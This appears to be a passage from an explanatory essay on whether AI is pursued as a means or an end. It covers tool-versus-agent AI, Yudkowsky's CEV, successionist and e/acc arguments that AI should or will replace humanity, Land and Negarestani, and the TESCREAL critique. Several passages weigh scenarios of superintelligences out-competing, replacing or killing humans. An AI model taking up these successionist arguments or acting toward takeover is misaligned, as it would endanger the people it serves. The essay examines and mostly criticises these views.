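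He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People leave the human out wherever the burden of human approval outweighs its benefit. A LessWrong post, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs, inside the machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. Karnofsky's answer is that the tool stops before acting, which is a real difference but may amount to a few lines of code.

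Events have supported Karnofsky's view that an AI could have a good deal of general ability without being an agent, and Yudkowsky's view that people would build agents anyway. The first widely used chatbots could discuss medicine, law and programming but did little except answer. Developers then turned similar systems into agents by connecting them to browsers and other software and letting them carry out their own suggestions in a loop. Companies now sell such agents largely because approving every step is slow and expensive. Karnofsky had offered the ease of separating calculation from action as a reason for optimism, but it also made these systems easy to turn into agents.

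Karnofsky had considered a race for power. He expected that anyone who released an agent without being very sure of it would do so out of short-sighted greed, ignoring both conventional wisdom and theories of Friendliness, so he recommended security measures to stop such people. He did not foresee that releasing imperfectly understood agents would become normal business practice. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that even developers who take precautions need the kind of security he recommended.

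His objection to launching an untested AI has held up better. Yudkowsky and Soares now make a similar argument about the first try against everyone who wants to build a superintelligence.

### How far the programme makes AI a means

A Friendly AI passes both tests for being a means. Yudkowsky would have had no use for one that benefited nobody, and he designed CEV so that the machine would shut down or replace itself if extrapolated humanity preferred that. When a correspondent asked why human beings should not improve themselves instead, he said there might be a better way than CEV, which he saw as giving humanity "a breathing space to grow up". In the 1990s he had been ready to let a superintelligence decide what human beings were for, but with CEV he wanted human wishes to determine its purpose.

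Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the machine serves what people would want if they were wiser, and may overrule what they say they want today. That makes it a different kind of means from Google Maps, whose route a driver can ignore. Once the machine is running, people can influence it only through its predictions about them, so whether it serves or governs them depends on how good those predictions are.

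AI also remained the one means on which every other aim depended. Yudkowsky believed that cheaper computing would sooner or later let careless people build a superintelligence, which would then destroy whatever anyone had achieved in medicine, politics or art. As he put it in 2004, the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". He thought somebody had to build a friendly superintelligence first to prevent this.

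In the meantime, Yudkowsky discouraged discussion of what the machine was ultimately for. On one mailing list, people had to donate to the Singularity Institute before they could argue about what kind of world CEV would create. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 allowed argument until the Singularity. People could still point out problems for free. Yudkowsky thought such arguments were enjoyable but useless, because nobody's intentions would matter until someone had solved the technical problem. If he was right about the danger, it was sensible to work on that problem first. But the institute's supporters therefore spent their time on the means and put off discussing the end, which is how goal displacement often begins.

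## Arguments that AI should replace humanity, or that intelligence is its own purpose

Yudkowsky designed CEV so that a superintelligence would serve human wishes. Successionists, who believe that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity, think this relationship should be reversed. They usually expect AI to become more valuable than people. A few philosophers go further and treat intelligence as its own purpose, regardless of who has it. The charge of treating AI as an end in itself fits these people much better than Yudkowsky, though most of them value AI for something it would carry, such as consciousness or growth.

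### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further and have kinds of experience that they can't imagine. Sigal Samuel attended the symposium for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

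In Faggella's view, the kind of being that carries consciousness can be replaced. A brilliant machine that felt nothing would have no claim to succeed anyone, while a race of conscious, much-improved animals might do as well as an AI. Faggella also values "potentia", by which he seems to mean all the powers that living things use to survive and act, which have grown from microbes to people. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in succession and now argues against it, takes potentia to mean something like "the spark of life". Faggella treats consciousness and potentia as ends in themselves, and AI as the most likely way to get more of them.

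Faggella does not want just any AI to take over. In the interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he sorts opinions by the future people want (preserving humanity, progressing beyond it, or "ascension" to something far greater) and by how they would get there (control, collaboration or openness). Someone can want ascension and still want governments to control the technology tightly on the way. Faggella has argued for international coordination because he fears that companies racing one another will build something powerful and worthless.

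Richard Sutton is a more eminent successionist. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession and not resist it. Two years later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he explained why he thinks it is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will tend to gain resources and power in the long run.

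All four claims could be true without succession being good. People know they will die, and most do not conclude that they should look forward to it. Sutton's case for welcoming AI rests instead on his view of cosmic history. He thinks the universe has passed from dust to stars to living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, and is now passing to minds designed by other minds. He says people can choose to regard these minds as their offspring and take pride in them. He would treat AI the way parents treat children, teaching it good principles without planning its life. But parents usually expect to be safe from their children, and his critics dispute that people could expect the same of AI.

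### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Based Beff Jezos. Verdon and his co-founders started from a theory in physics that matter driven by a source of energy tends to organise itself in ways that use up more of that energy. They interpreted this tendency as the "will of the universe", favouring larger and more intelligent civilisations, and proposed to advance it by developing technology as fast as possible. According to Vox, Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" based on faith in this drive.

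He also wrote that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not care whether minds run on cells or chips. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Alexander, 2024) quotes a blunter statement from an e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Both statements express indifference about who does the growing. Indifference is not a preference for AI, so Verdon's manifesto doesn't make AI a final end. Its end is growth, and AI is the fastest means to it.

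Growth is a strange thing to want for its own sake, since a forest fire also uses up energy very quickly and nobody considers that a moral achievement. Verdon could answer that he means growth in intelligent civilisation, but then he needs a reason to value intelligence, and he can't get one from physics. Many people who put "e/acc" in their social media profiles probably mean only that they like technology and dislike regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but that doesn't amount to endorsing human extinction.

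### Land: no goal higher than intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, holds that intelligence is its own purpose. He thought capitalism was turning into an artificial superintelligence, with people as its temporary parts. He wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In a June 2026 Aeon essay quoted by Mind Matters (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê says that Land found this prospect joyous. According to the passages in Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), Lê also thinks that Land's ideas now reach everyone from Tucker Carlson to technology entrepreneurs, mostly in distorted forms. Some later accelerationists hope that a crash will restore conservative traditions, which Land's original theory leaves no room for.

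On his blog, Land argued against the orthogonality thesis, starting from instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky also accepts. But Land thought that nature had never produced any goals except means such as survival and resources, and that what people call final ends are means that grew out of proportion. For example, animals needed food to survive, and some of their descendants came to pursue fine food for its own sake. He also argued that a mind that puts all its effort into improving itself will out-compete one that diverts some of that effort to anything else, so in the long run only intelligence that pursues more intelligence will be left.

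Suppose two AIs start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its growth on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. The first will be about two and a half times as large as the second after a century, and about 96 times as large after five centuries. If size decides which AI survives, the one that makes paperclips will lose.

But a patient paperclip maximiser would not make any paperclips yet. It would see that making them early would lose it the universe, so it would reinvest everything and grow at 10 per cent like its rival until it had no more competitors to fear. Competition selects for how an agent behaves while the competition lasts, so it would not favour a mind that wants intelligence for its own sake over one that is growing now to pursue another goal later. Land can reply that no mind could rewrite itself for so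 long and keep caring about paperclips, and the young Yudkowsky made the same prediction about arbitrary goals. But the AI that wanted chocolate would have a motive to protect its goal through every rewrite.

By both tests, Land values intelligence as more than a means. He would want it to grow even if it benefited nobody, and no benefit to people could replace it. It is less clear that intelligence is his ultimate goal. Lê says Land's deepest commitment is to "an absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real". If so, Land ultimately wants knowledge, which superintelligence will have. Yudkowsky wanted something like this in 1996, but he hoped to learn what was right, which Land does not expect.

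### Negarestani: reason that answers to reasons

Reza Negarestani, the philosophical neo-rationalist, also denies that intelligence is a tool for goals that come from somewhere else. He uses "intelligence" in his school's sense, to mean the practice of giving and revising reasons. A person can apply this practice to any goal, including innate ones, so reason has authority over every goal. Reason is its own end in that sense, but this does not imply that the universe should contain as much computing power as possible.

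Negarestani attacked Land in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published in the journal Triple Ampersand in December 2025. One target is Land's argument about a superintelligence he calls Pythia, after the priestess who delivered the oracles at Delphi. Land reasons that if everything we want leads through Pythia, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but he doesn't really want oxygen instead of writing. He is plainly right that even the only means to every other end is still a means.

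He also objects that Land treats winning as a justification. "Out-compete" describes who is left at the end, not whether they deserved to be. A trait found among the winners may not be what made them win, since it may have come along with something else that did. Similarly, a high price shows what people with money will pay under the present arrangements, some of which rest on coercion, but it can't show whether those arrangements are good.

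Land's defenders would say that he is making a prediction, and that the demand for reasons is just another human habit that will disappear. That defence may protect the prediction, but it leaves Land unable to say why anyone should welcome that future or why they shouldn't try to stop it. Negarestani makes this objection, accusing Land of offering "only time will tell" as a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete.

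For Negarestani, "human" is a status that anything able to bind itself by norms can acquire, including a machine. People would then owe that machine recognition, and it would be wrong to keep it as a tool. A machine without this ability would have no authority over anyone, however powerful it was, and he calls worshipping one "coronation without jurisdiction". In his view, present AI models don't qualify because they project futures that they cannot want.

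A paperclip maximiser that could not question its goal of making paperclips would not be fully intelligent by Negarestani's definition, but Yudkowsky would call it highly intelligent. Part of this disagreement is only about the word "intelligence", since the machine would kill people just as effectively under either definition. The substantive question is whether understanding reasons would change a machine's goals. Negarestani's definition can't answer it, because a machine might take part in arguments perfectly well and still pursue the same goals.

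### Who wants humanity replaced?

Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers in order to attend the New York symposium. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. A couple of dozen people went on to drinks at a hotel. A biologist there hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, though he did not think everyone would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because the human spirit would live on in AI trained on human writing.

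Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. Her reporting does show that some people in important positions hold it, but a successionist symposium is a bad place to find out how many do. An earlier symposium in San Francisco drew about 100 people to a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Some people presumably attend such events to argue, as Carson did, and others to enjoy the setting.

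These accounts are anecdotes, and the result of a proper survey would depend a good deal on its wording. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, only better than everyone dying. He would say that AI will take over, but might well say that it shouldn't. A survey that asked only whether he could accept it would group him with the enthusiasts on Samuel's balcony. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, found this resignation common, but it is different from successionism.

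The remarks of famous people are just as hard to classify. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role, so many readers thought he had changed sides. Yet Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the same phrase in 2017 for a fate he wanted to avoid. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he thought people could either be a biological bootloader and then fade away, or merge with the machines. More recently, he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and not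 "entities to replace them".

Proposals for humans to merge with AI complicate the term "successionism". In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the term covers only people who would hand the world to a separate AI, and leaves out those who would have humans turn themselves into something no longer human, a position Torres also calls pro-extinctionist. The distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the label "pro-extinctionist", because someone who uploads his mind to a computer hopes to survive the change.

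The LessWrong post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain the view's appeal. People who build AI want to be heroes and to believe that the future will be good, but many of them also think their work might kill everyone. Successionism resolves this conflict by making the deaths part of a happy ending. The post concedes that this is one of the less common ways to resolve it, and that others tell themselves it is better for the good guys to build AI first. This may well explain why some engineers like the idea, but it is not evidence that the idea is false, since people can have bad motives for believing true things.

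### The successionist argument

The argument itself has three premises:

1. The value of a mind does not depend on what it is made of.
2. Artificial minds could have more of whatever makes minds valuable.
3. We should favour more value over less.

The argument's conclusion is that we should let artificial minds succeed us. Each premise sounds plausible when stated this briefly, and people who find the conclusion monstrous often disagree about which premise to reject.

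If an exploding star killed a distant civilisation whose members had friendships, jokes, music and a long history, most people would think something terrible had happened, even if the victims' bodies contained no carbon. Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who called Yudkowsky's story of doom unfalsifiable, applies the same reasoning to machines in *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months*. He thinks future AIs will probably be moral patients, and that anyone who wants to treat them differently from people needs a better reason than that they are made of silicon.

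Almost all rationalists accept this, as Yudkowsky did when he hoped to avoid making an AI that was a person. Some people in the wider effective altruist movement consider certain posthuman futures very good, according to the EA Forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?*.

The writer Erik Hoel is one of the few who reject the premise. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* he takes it as a moral axiom that the future deserves our concern only as long as it is recognisably human, because otherwise our ethics would stop making sense. Murder, he argues, means little to a mind that can copy itself without limit, or to one the size of a planet. He is right that we couldn't judge such lives with much confidence. But being unable to tell how well a stranger's life is going doesn't show that it is worthless, and Hoel's axiom would also exclude the aliens with their jokes and music if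 they were strange enough.

### A future with nobody in it

Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels in which no one was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Such a society might run perfect factories and send probes to other galaxies, so it would have plenty of intelligence by the movement's definition, but most people would see no value in it. The example is compatible with the premise that artificial minds *could* have more of what is valuable. But the argument for letting actual machines succeed us also depends on the claim that the ones we are likely to build *would* have more of it.

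Scott Alexander's 2024 essay is mostly about the gap between two kinds of AI successor. In his optimistic story, AIs resemble the robots of science fiction, with hopes, political quarrels and monuments to great robots of the past, and they remember us fondly. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all human records because they contain useful atoms. He expects something in between. Consciousness may come with any advanced information processing, or with only a small part of it. Millions of copies of one model might form a nation of individuals or something more like a hive. A machine needs physics to make better paperclips, but it has no obvious use for music, which people may have only as a by-product of how their brains developed.

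Barnett is more hopeful in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, and regards AIs that do not share human preferences as comparable in moral value to people. He argues that if consciousness is a physical process, we should expect AIs to have it too, and that AIs that learn from human writing will probably take on much of what humans care about. The first argument needs a further assumption, because computers do not carry out every physical process (digestion, for example). The second is stronger, but a machine can learn to write about grief from human writing without feeling any.

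Yudkowsky disagrees with the successionists about what current AI development will produce. In a podcast interview, he said he would ultimately give up humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences who cared about one another, were aware of the world and had fun. He does not believe that this choice is available. He expects the AIs that companies are now trying to build to kill everyone and put nothing worthwhile in our place. He and Faggella could therefore agree about what a worthy successor would be like but disagree about whether present methods have any real chance of producing one. Yudkowsky's own standard for a successor has changed since 2000, when he was prepared to admire one for its intelligence alone, in what he called the "Shiva-Singularity", and he now asks whether it would be happy and kind.

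In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Paul Christiano wrote that an AI civilisation might turn out well because it shares our goals, or because it flourishes in its own way and we are glad for it. If making AI share our goals proves too hard, people might still manage to build a successor of the second kind, one they would not regret. But Christiano did not think that every machine with preferences would be such a successor. One of his ideas was that we have more reason to be generous to a civilisation that would have been generous to us if our positions had been reversed. He also worried that people would sympathise with AIs for poor reasons, and a company that wants customers to love its chatbot has an incentive to encourage such sympathy.

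### A successor that kills

Alexander considers AIs that are conscious and delightful but intend to kill us. He compares them to a fleet of aliens who have hopes and dreams and are more advanced than we are, but are coming to Earth to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. If someone found a clever way to defeat the aliens, he thinks even Larry Page would want to use it. He argues that this would not be prejudice, just as it wasn't racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander concludes that rights to life, liberty and property come before comparisons of worth, and that he would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace us by force.

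His case challenges the premise that we should favour more value over less, at least as successionists use it. Most people think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and give his organs to five others, even though five lives contain more value than one. A strict utilitarian may accept the killing in principle. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) raises the possibility that if consciousness is what gives a being moral standing, the interests of AI systems could outweigh those of humans, individually or in total. Anyone who accepts that reasoning might also have to put insects ahead of humans.

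The premise also conflates making minds better off with making more minds. Samuel objects to the successionists that value is always value to someone. A conscious AI would be someone too, so her objection gives no reason to neglect one that already exists, but it does count against a duty to create one. Faggella's successor would lose nothing if nobody built it, while the people it replaced would lose their lives if it were built and killed them. Philosophers disagree about whether the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, and successionists need it to be a very strong reason.

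Even someone who grants all of this should usually be in no hurry to launch a successor. Suppose a worthy successor is worth 1,000, an unworthy one 0, and a future of ordinary human beings 1. If an AI launched today has an even chance of being worthy, launching it has an expected value of 500. If a century of research would raise the chance to 90 per cent, waiting is worth 900, minus any value lost to the delay. Launching now would be the better choice only if the delay destroyed more than four-ninths of the successor's value, and a century is very short on the cosmic timescale that Sutton and Faggella like to use. The reply is that someone careless may launch first, but that is a reason to stop the careless person, which leads to the controls that rationalists ask for and e/acc's founders reject.

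### Replacement by consent

Humanity could be replaced without violence. Suppose that over 300 years people have fewer and fewer children and grow fond of their AIs, and that the last human dies at a great age, leaving her house to a machine she has known all her life. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Alignment and succession* distinguishes this from the kind of successionism whose goal is to maximise some formula for value. The commenter writes that replacing everyone with copies of one of today's chatbots would be crazy, if only because the system couldn't keep itself going, but that people may one day find a particular AI so compassionate and poetic that they choose it as their descendant.

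Robin Hanson has defended something close to this for years. He regards AIs as descendants of humanity, built by us and trained on our culture, and he thinks that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. We might also dislike the values of our biological descendants a few thousand years from now, just as our ancestors would dislike a good deal about us. He sees no reason to be much more alarmed by AI descendants than by biological ones.

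This is a serious objection to anyone who wants the future to keep present human values exactly, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who expects values to grow and whose CEV was supposed to predict how. He worries less about changed opinions than about whether our successors will feel pain, get bored and love somebody. A human great-great-grandchild almost certainly will, because she will inherit the kind of brain that does. Barnett and Alexander could not settle whether an AI inherits any of this from human text.

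The slow case depends on whether people really consent. A man who accepts the rule of machines because he thinks nobody can stop it, like the one Teslo met, has barely consented, and he cannot consent for his neighbours. Another problem is that Altman's merger may not last. Alexander points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the human partner now adds nothing. He expects a merged human and AI to fall behind a pure AI in the same way.

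The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares the rationalists' fear of AI but criticises the outlook behind it. In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he describes Yudkowsky's attitude as "deep atheism", a distrust of nature that extends to intelligence itself. On this view, nothing in the universe will look after what we care about unless we make it. Carlsmith finds much of this convincing, and illustrates it with the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived lovingly among grizzly bears in Alaska until one ate him.

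But Carlsmith notices that the same distrust applies to people. If a future is nearly worthless unless it follows from exactly the right values, then other people are a danger too, since their values would also drift away from ours if they became wise and powerful enough. The argument for controlling AIs would also be an argument for each of us to control everyone else. In ordinary life, instead of seeking control, people respect one another's property, keep their promises and leave room for ways of life they would never choose. Carlsmith would like people to treat AIs with some of that decency, without forgetting that AIs, like the bear, may be dangerous. In *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella describes his guest's idea of a successor as a wiser civilisation powered by AI, which falls well short of handing the world to a machine.

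CEV meets part of this criticism, since every living person would have an equal say in it, but machines would have none.

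## The TESCREAL critique

Rationalists and successionists want very different things from AI, but Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres regard both as products of a single tradition. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. Longtermists hold that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics. In 2023 the two coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Cosmists want "posthuman" minds to spread through the universe. These minds would be as different from ours as ours are from those of our distant ancestors.

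Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in April 2024 in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. They argue that the seven movements share members, money and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and look forward to the same posthuman utopia. They think the hope of this utopia drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could handle almost any intellectual task, and gives companies an excuse for the harm they do now. A reader could accept the evidence about members and money but doubt their other claims.

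### Who belongs to the bundle

Several people have documented ties to more than one of the movements. Globaia, a group that makes scientific visualisations, has sorted the paper's evidence by movement, and Yudkowsky appears under extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, helped found longtermism and influenced effective altruism. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", took part in the Extropian movement and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

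The evidence about money is harder to interpret. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, names eight current and former billionaires, including Thiel, Tallinn and Andreessen, who have together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. But not all of the money given to the bundle is for AGI, since Open Philanthropy, through which Moskovitz funds effective altruism, pays for charities that help people alive today as well as for work on the distant future.

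Overlapping membership also does not mean that people in one movement accept the doctrines of the others. Suppose that four-fifths of the people who accept any one of the seven doctrines also accept the next on the list, whatever else they believe. Each neighbouring pair then overlaps heavily, but only 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of the people who accept the first doctrine accept all seven.

The writer Ozy Brennan makes a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk. Brennan accuses Torres of acting as if everyone who believes one of these ideas believes the rest, although it is fairly common for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions people make about AGI, likewise lists Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk imagining their target as more uniform than it is.

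Gebru and Torres acknowledge in the paper that not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI holds these views. They have sometimes been less careful elsewhere. In May 2023, according to People of Color in Tech (2023), Gebru tweeted that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. That standard would place almost anyone who takes the danger of rogue AI seriously in the bundle.

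### Descent from eugenics

Francis Galton founded modern eugenics in the nineteenth century, and his followers tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date the second to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

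Huxley's career shows that transhumanism and eugenics share an ancestor, but not what transhumanists believe now. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, yet people don't assume that economists who use them support eugenics. The shared ancestry matters if what made eugenics objectionable has survived in transhumanism. The first eugenicists ranked people by inherited worth, and governments acting on their ideas forced sterilisation on those ranked lowest. Modern transhumanists generally want people to choose their own enhancements, so they have dropped the compulsion. Whether they have also dropped the ranking has to be judged from what they have said and done.

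Gebru and Torres have better evidence here. They cite 1996 messages in which leading figures on the Extropians mailing list ranked races by intelligence. In one, Bostrom, then a postgraduate student, wrote that white people were more intelligent than black people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical overview of speculation about AI, objects that the apology partly defended eugenics and did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence.

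Gebru and Torres also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers to humanity. The phrase refers to the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. This is weaker evidence than the email, because Bostrom added that human evolution was so slow that new technology would overtake it before the problem mattered.

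Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a more recent example, a score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", which the Centre for Effective Altruism tested as a way of rating people. Candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and earned them only for an IQ above 120. People who worked on AI scored highest, and people who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. The score measured how useful someone would be, not how much their life was worth, but it is fair for critics to bring up the history of IQ when an organisation marks people down for average intelligence.

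These cases show that some prominent people in the bundle have ranked human beings by intelligence, but not that the rationalist argument about AI depends on such a ranking. Grba traces the idea of an intelligence explosion through the history of computing, from John von Neumann, who considered runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it, to Good and then to Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky says he found his life's work in a paragraph by Vinge. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, gave every living person's wishes the same starting weight, which is hard to reconcile with a eugenic ranking. The suspicion of such a ranking better fits his views in 2000, when he thought a more intelligent successor might be worth dying for.

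Brennan's reply does not discuss the eugenics argument.

### The posthuman future

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and says its core vision is to re-engineer the human species into a "superior new race" of posthumans. This fairly describes what many transhumanists and cosmists want. But rationalist methods can serve any goal, so a critic who says that rationalists share the vision needs to cite particular rationalists. Some supporting texts exist, such as the passages in which the young Yudkowsky hoped that every human being would grow in mind without limit and never die.

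Critics find some of their best evidence in the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's 2002 paper. The definition covers any event that would permanently keep humanity from realising its potential, and so includes a failure to reach technological maturity. Grba points out that this puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but make no major technological progress. Most people would not regard that future as a catastrophe. Anyone who does must think that human life as we know it, even at its best, is only a stage on the way to something else.

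Longtermists then multiply the number of possible future people by the reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ saves 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, about 125 million times the number of people now alive. Torres asks "what exactly is off the table" when the goal is paradise.

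Brennan answers that hardly anyone reasons this way. Philosophers in these movements treat such results as paradoxes and try to resolve them. People who have reorganised their lives around AI risk usually expect powerful AI within decades, and don't claim to be acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Longtermism by itself might even make climate change more important, because the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Longtermists work on AI instead because they believe AI is more likely to kill everyone.

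This is a good defence of Yudkowsky, whose present argument doesn't need the 10⁵⁸. He predicts that a superintelligence would kill everybody now alive, which would be reason enough to stop it even if nobody else were ever born. It is a less complete defence of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote in 2019 that we may "simply ignore" an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Brennan replies that what is good for people in the short run is usually good in the long run too, because war and political instability make later disasters more likely. That is probably true, but this reasoning treats people now living as means, since a child's malaria matters chiefly because of its effect on the future. If curing her made no difference to the year 3000, the calculation would give almost no reason to do it.

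### Does the vision drive the race?

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres ask why researchers in their own field so often treat AGI as an "unquestioned goal". They attribute this to ideology, and they have some evidence from AGI's pioneers. Goertzel, who helped write the first book on AGI, said his aim was "transhuman AGI". Torres accepts that companies also want profits, but regards the TESCREAL bundle as "no less integral" to their motives.

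The 2024 paper's title referred only to a TESCREAL bundle, but Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, makes the stronger claim that the AGI race "emerged out of" a TESCREAL movement that began in the early 1990s. Ideas can form a bundle just by resembling one another and appealing to the same people, whereas members of a movement usually know they belong to it. Most of the people in question have never called themselves TESCREAL, except as a joke.

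Even if transhumanists began the race, other motives may keep it going. An investor can want profits without having heard of cosmism, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. To show that the vision drives the race today, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that companies would behave differently without it. Quotations from founders can't show that, because a founder who hopes to live for ever may build the same machine as one who hopes to get rich.

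The paper's account of present harms is more persuasive, partly because most of it does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system that has a definite purpose, for example by loading a bridge until it bends or checking a scanner against known tumours. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has said what it is for. Larger systems also use more energy and train on datasets too big to document properly, and Gebru and Torres say that marginalised groups suffer most from this. Companies that describe their products as if they were human can more easily avoid blame for what the products do.

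Yudkowsky also thinks that companies can't make such a system safe, though for different reasons. The attack on Hugging Face gives both arguments some support. A sceptic about either eugenics or superintelligence could accept everything in the previous paragraph.

Gebru and Torres also complain that companies use talk of extinction to present themselves as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products. Grba describes how leading firms can benefit from such talk. They warn that AGI could be catastrophic and that not every developer can be trusted with it, then conclude that governments should license only the prominent ones. This suspicion is reasonable when a company warns of catastrophe and keeps building, but it makes little sense when applied to someone who wants all the companies to stop, since that person isn't seeking a licence.

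### The vehicle and the destination

Gebru and Torres describe AGI as the means by which the bundle's adherents hope to reach utopia, a posthuman civilisation that has abolished disease and death and spread to the stars. They do not claim that the adherents value AI for its own sake, and their title refers to utopia "through artificial general intelligence". Of the five readings of the charge, theirs is the only one on which AI is the single means to every other end.

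Some of their language suggests that AI is wanted as an end in itself. According to Jaiswal, they describe a "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god", and people do not usually think of a god as a means. But they cite no rationalist who says that a superintelligence would be worth having if it benefited nobody. The closest is an old passage by Yudkowsky about the "Shiva-Singularity", which he has repudiated. The phrase "unquestioned goal" in the abstract is closer to a charge of goal displacement, and they direct it at the whole field of AI. A doctoral student who works on AGI because everyone in the laboratory does may never have valued it for its own sake or thought about utopia.

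In later writing on "pro-extinctionism", Torres makes a more serious accusation. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres believes that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction mean only the final kind, and could accept the end of our species as long as something posthuman carried on.

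It is useful to ask anyone who promises to save humanity which kind of humanity they mean. But Torres's accusation does not show that the accused value AI as an end in itself, because many of them would be satisfied with a race of greatly altered biological people. The label "pro-extinctionist" also covers people with very different intentions. Torres could fairly say that Yudkowsky accepts human extinction in principle, since he would give up humanity for happy and kind superintelligences as a last resort. But Yudkowsky spends his time trying to stop the people whose machines he expects to kill us. The label is a strange one for him because it implies that he favors an outcome he would accept only as a last resort.

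### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

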